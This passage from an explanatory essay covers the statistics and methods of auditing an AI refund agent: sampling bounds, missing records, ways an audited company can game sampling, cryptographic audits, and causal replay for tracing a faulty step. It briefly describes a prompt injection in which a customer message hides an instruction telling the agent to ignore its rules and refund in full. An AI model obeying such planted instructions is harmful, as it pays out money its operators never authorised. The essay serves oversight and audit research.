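Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

With 3,000 interactions, the bound is 0.1 percent. In a month of 1,000,000 interactions, a perfectly clean sample is therefore still compatible with about 1,000 violations. The sample is also likely to miss rarer faults altogether:

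| True rate | Violations a month | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3% |

The agent that pays a wrong amount once in 10,000 interactions would pass this audit about three times out of four. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of its mistakes, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 interactions, which would take 500 hours at one minute each.

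The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reports zero events should ask how thorough the search was. If the auditor notices only 80 percent of the violations in the text, the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent, or 1,250 a month. A classifier used in place of a human reader also makes errors, and the calculation must correct for them.

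The sample also has to suit the question. Large refunds make up 2 percent of the retailer's interactions, so a random sample of 3,000 interactions contains only about 60 of them. Even if all 60 had approval, up to about 5 percent of large refunds, or 1,000 a month, might have lacked it. An auditor interested in approvals should sample from the 20,000 large refunds directly. If all 3,000 refunds in that sample had approval, up to about 20 a month might have lacked it.

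### Repeated checks and related interactions

A bound calculated for one sample no longer holds if the auditor keeps sampling until the result looks good. Suppose the auditor draws a new sample each time it finds a violation and the retailer announces a fix. If the fixes leave the true violation rate at 0.1 percent, each sample of 3,000 has a 5 percent chance of containing no violations. Over five samples, the chance that at least one is clean is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵), so a report that mentioned only the clean sample would be misleading.

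*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a similar problem for testers who decide when to stop as results arrive. It calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and this bound is designed to stay valid however often the tester checks. In tests on synthetic data, the method came close to its intended reliability. An auditor can also use a simpler method, which is to choose the sample size in advance and report every sample drawn.

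Related interactions cause a different error. Suppose the retailer supplies the full histories of 600 customers, with five interactions each, for a total of 3,000. If the agent misreads the policy only for certain types of account, all five of a customer's interactions will be right or wrong together. The auditor then has only 600 independent observations, so a clean result gives a bound of 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Choosing 3,000 individual interactions at random from the whole month avoids this problem.

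*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction in calibrating detectors of AI-written text. It counts documents because the words in one document are not independent tests.

### Samples that the company can influence

The rule of three does not apply if the retailer chooses the 3,000 interactions. A company that wants to pass the audit can bias the result deliberately, but even an honest choice can bias it, as when METR's first set of transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion.

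Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate several of them. A company can report old figures, pick the most favourable of several defensible measurements, or behave honestly only in the periods it expects an auditor to check. It can also shrink the evidence. Their simulated auditor challenges a reported rate p if it differs from the true one by more than

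1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of cases behind the report, plus any tolerance the rules allow. Suppose the retailer reports that supervisors opened the order in 40 percent of reviews, but the true figure is 35 percent. With 1,000 cases and no added tolerance, the limit is 3.0 percentage points, so the auditor challenges the report. With 100 cases, it is 9.6 points, and the false report passes.

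A minimum sample size blocks that tactic, and a random audit schedule hidden from the company makes it harder for the company to behave well only when watched. The simulations use invented companies, so they show which tactics can defeat which rules but not how often real companies try them.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses cryptography to hide which test inputs the auditor selects. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of inputs, and the auditor then retrieves the model's answers to a random subset. Because the provider can't tell which inputs were selected, it can't prepare better answers for just those.

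For existing records, the retailer could first send the auditor the root of a Merkle tree covering the whole month. The auditor would then draw 3,000 random positions, and the retailer would supply the records at those positions with inclusion proofs. This prevents the retailer from replacing an embarrassing record after learning that the auditor selected it. The auditor would still need an outside count to detect records left out of the tree.

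Rules under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already require auditors to justify their sample size and sampling technique (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025, *Doing Audits Right?*). An audit of a refund agent should do the same and state who drew the sample.

### How missing records widen the answer

Random sampling cannot reach interactions that left no usable record. In the earlier example, about 83 percent of the retailer's interactions have a complete record, or 829,350 of 1,000,000. Suppose the auditor checks all of these and finds violations in 1 percent, which is about 8,300. The other 170,650 interactions could contain no violations, or every one of them could be a violation:

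- Lowest possible rate: 8,300 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.8 percent.
- Highest possible rate: (8,300 + 170,650) / 1,000,000 ≈ 17.9 percent.

The upper figure is implausible as an estimate, but an auditor cannot rule it out from the records. Reporting 1 percent for the whole month would mean assuming that interactions without records resemble those with records. That assumption could easily be wrong if, for example, a department with poor controls had also switched off text capture. *Missing data as data* uses burglary reports as an example. If 99 percent of residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare in the city, but if only 10 percent have answered, one can infer little from the silence of the rest.

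Reading more of the available records doesn't help. Even if the auditor found no violations in a random 3,000 of the 829,350, the upper bound for the whole month would be about 17 percent, almost all of it from the missing records. The auditor can narrow the range in two ways:

- **Defend an assumption.** If there is good reason to think that violations are at most ten times as common in the missing interactions, the upper limit falls from 17.9 to about 2.5 percent. The finding should state the assumption.
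- **Recover a sample.** The auditor could choose 300 of the missing interactions at random and reconstruct them from bank records and customers' copies. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit falls to about 1.0 percent.

Recovering 300 cases would therefore tell the auditor more about the month than reading another 100,000 complete records.

### Why did the agent do it?

The step that carries out a harmful action is often not the one that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent decided to pay one step earlier.

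An auditor could have a language model read the transcript and identify the faulty step. Shah reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task, was about 14 percent. Newer models may do better, but they would still be inferring a cause from a description of what happened.

Shah instead tests the run by experiment. The software returns to one step, lets the model choose again, and continues to the end with simulated tools. It repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Because repeating an early step also changes everything after it, Shah identifies the cause as the latest step at which a new choice still measurably changes the outcome.

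*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes another intervention method, CausalFlow, which replaces a step in a failed run with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds.

### Separating a step's effect from chance

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a September 2026 paper by Ajay Mahale, refines Shah's method, mainly by reusing the original run's random numbers in the later steps. A later step then changes only if the altered step affects it.

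Mahale tests this on an artificial chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. In refund terms, they could be a greeting, a policy lookup, a status note and a payment. The greeting and the note have no effect on the outcome. The payment follows the lookup 90 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

0.5 × lookup + 0.5 × payment.

In the run under study, the lookup and the payment are both 1, so the outcome is 1. The table lists the average change in the outcome when the software repeats each step:

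| Repeated step | Later steps use new random numbers | Later steps reuse the original ones | Later steps held at their original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy lookup | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Status note | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the irrelevant greeting appears as important as the policy lookup, because repeating the greeting also repeats the lookup, which comes out as 0 half the time. Reusing the original numbers removes this error. The last column shows only each step's direct effect. Half of the lookup's influence is direct, and the other half comes through the payment.

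A measured effect of zero can still be misleading. In about one run in ten, the payment does the opposite of the lookup. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the lookup returns, so the lookup's measured total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. Repeating a step also reveals nothing about its effect if the model always makes the same choice there. An auditor who finds no effect should therefore check for these conditions before reporting that the step was irrelevant.

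Different definitions of "cause" also select different steps. In all 60 runs of the chain, the cause under Shah's rule was the payment, the last point at which the outcome could change. In 52 of those runs, the policy lookup had the largest effect under Mahale's method. Both answers are reasonable, so an auditor who reports a cause has to specify which definition they used.

Mahale worked out the correct values by hand and checked that the software reproduced them. This is good evidence that the calculations are right for the artificial chain, but it provides no evidence about real agents. Mahale also published a plan for an experiment to test whether common monitoring signals, such as how long a step took, point to the steps that mattered. Mahale could not run the experiment because no live regulated system was available.

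### The records needed to establish a cause

Mahale lists twelve requirements for records and groups them into levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system in general | Technical documentation and whatever events the provider chooses to log |
| L1 | Reconstruct the steps behind one decision | The order and type of each step, its inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule for scoring the outcome |
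| L2 | Repeat one step while controlling the rest | The source of the random numbers, the model's probabilities, software and hardware versions, the outside data each tool read, and which tools are safe to run again |
| L3 | Defend the result in a dispute | Records kept as long as the technical documentation, a list of who holds each part, and the number of cases in which the method gave no usable result |

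A retailer that logs message text and tool results could reach L1, but to reach L2 with a commercial model it would need the provider to supply the random-number source and the probabilities. Mahale considers the probabilities the most expensive item to store. Setting up the random numbers properly takes no extra effort during design, but nobody can add them to an old record. L3 would also conflict with the retailer's plan to delete most text after 30 days, since the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

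Without L2 records, an auditor can still test a specific explanation, for example that an outdated policy document led the agent to propose 180 euros instead of 192. The auditor disconnects the payment tool and sends the stored prompt to the model 100 times with the old document and 100 times with the new one. If the model proposes 180 euros in 97 of the runs with the old document and 192 euros in 96 of the runs with the new one, the document clearly affects the proposal, and the old version very likely explains the original 180 euros. The test requires the same model version to still be available. It cannot explain the supervisor's approval, because she can't repeat her decision without knowing what followed.

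### Wording that matches the evidence

Auditors already distinguish between "limited" assurance and "reasonable" assurance, which means greater confidence. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), some internal-audit standards allow auditors to give limited assurance when they have had limited access to evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, from which readers could learn how far to rely on an audit and which errors it could not rule out.

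These labels describe a whole audit, but each finding needs equally careful wording. Shi and DiFranzo advise against using "verified" on its own. A report should name who checked the claim, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the system, and when they stopped checking. For example, "The auditor matched all 20,000 large refunds to the bank's list and the approval log" gives a reader more to judge than "approvals verified".

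The table applies this to the refund agent, from the weakest evidence to the strongest within each kind of question:

| Question | Evidence | Permissible finding | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The approval log for that hour is missing | "The records do not establish whether anyone approved this refund." | "Nobody approved this refund." |
| One case | Only the retailer's own log shows a click | "The retailer's log records an approval under staff number 27." | "The supervisor reviewed this refund." |
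| One case | The bank's record, the approval log and the policy version agree | "This refund was paid after approval, as the policy required." | "The supervisor understood the order." |
| All cases | One proven refund without approval | "The claim that every large refund had approval is false." | "Supervisors often skip approvals." |
| All cases | The auditor matched every large refund on the bank's complete list to an approval | "Every large refund this month had a recorded approval." | "Human oversight was effective." |
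| Rate | A clean sample that the retailer selected | "The selected records contain no violations." | Any rate for the whole month |
| Rate | Violations in 1% of records, with 83% coverage | "The rate was between 0.8 and 17.9 percent." | "The rate was 1 percent." |
| Rate | A clean random sample of 3,000, with full coverage | "With 95 percent confidence, the rate was below about 0.1 percent." | "There were no violations." |
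| Cause | A language model's reading of the transcript | "The outdated policy is a possible cause." | "The outdated policy caused the error." |
| Cause | Repeated runs in which only the policy document changed | "Changing the document changed the proposed amount in nearly all reruns." | "The document was the only cause." |
| Cause | Controlled replay of the original run with L2 records | "Under the stated definition of cause, the policy lookup changed the outcome of this run." | "The provider is legally responsible." |
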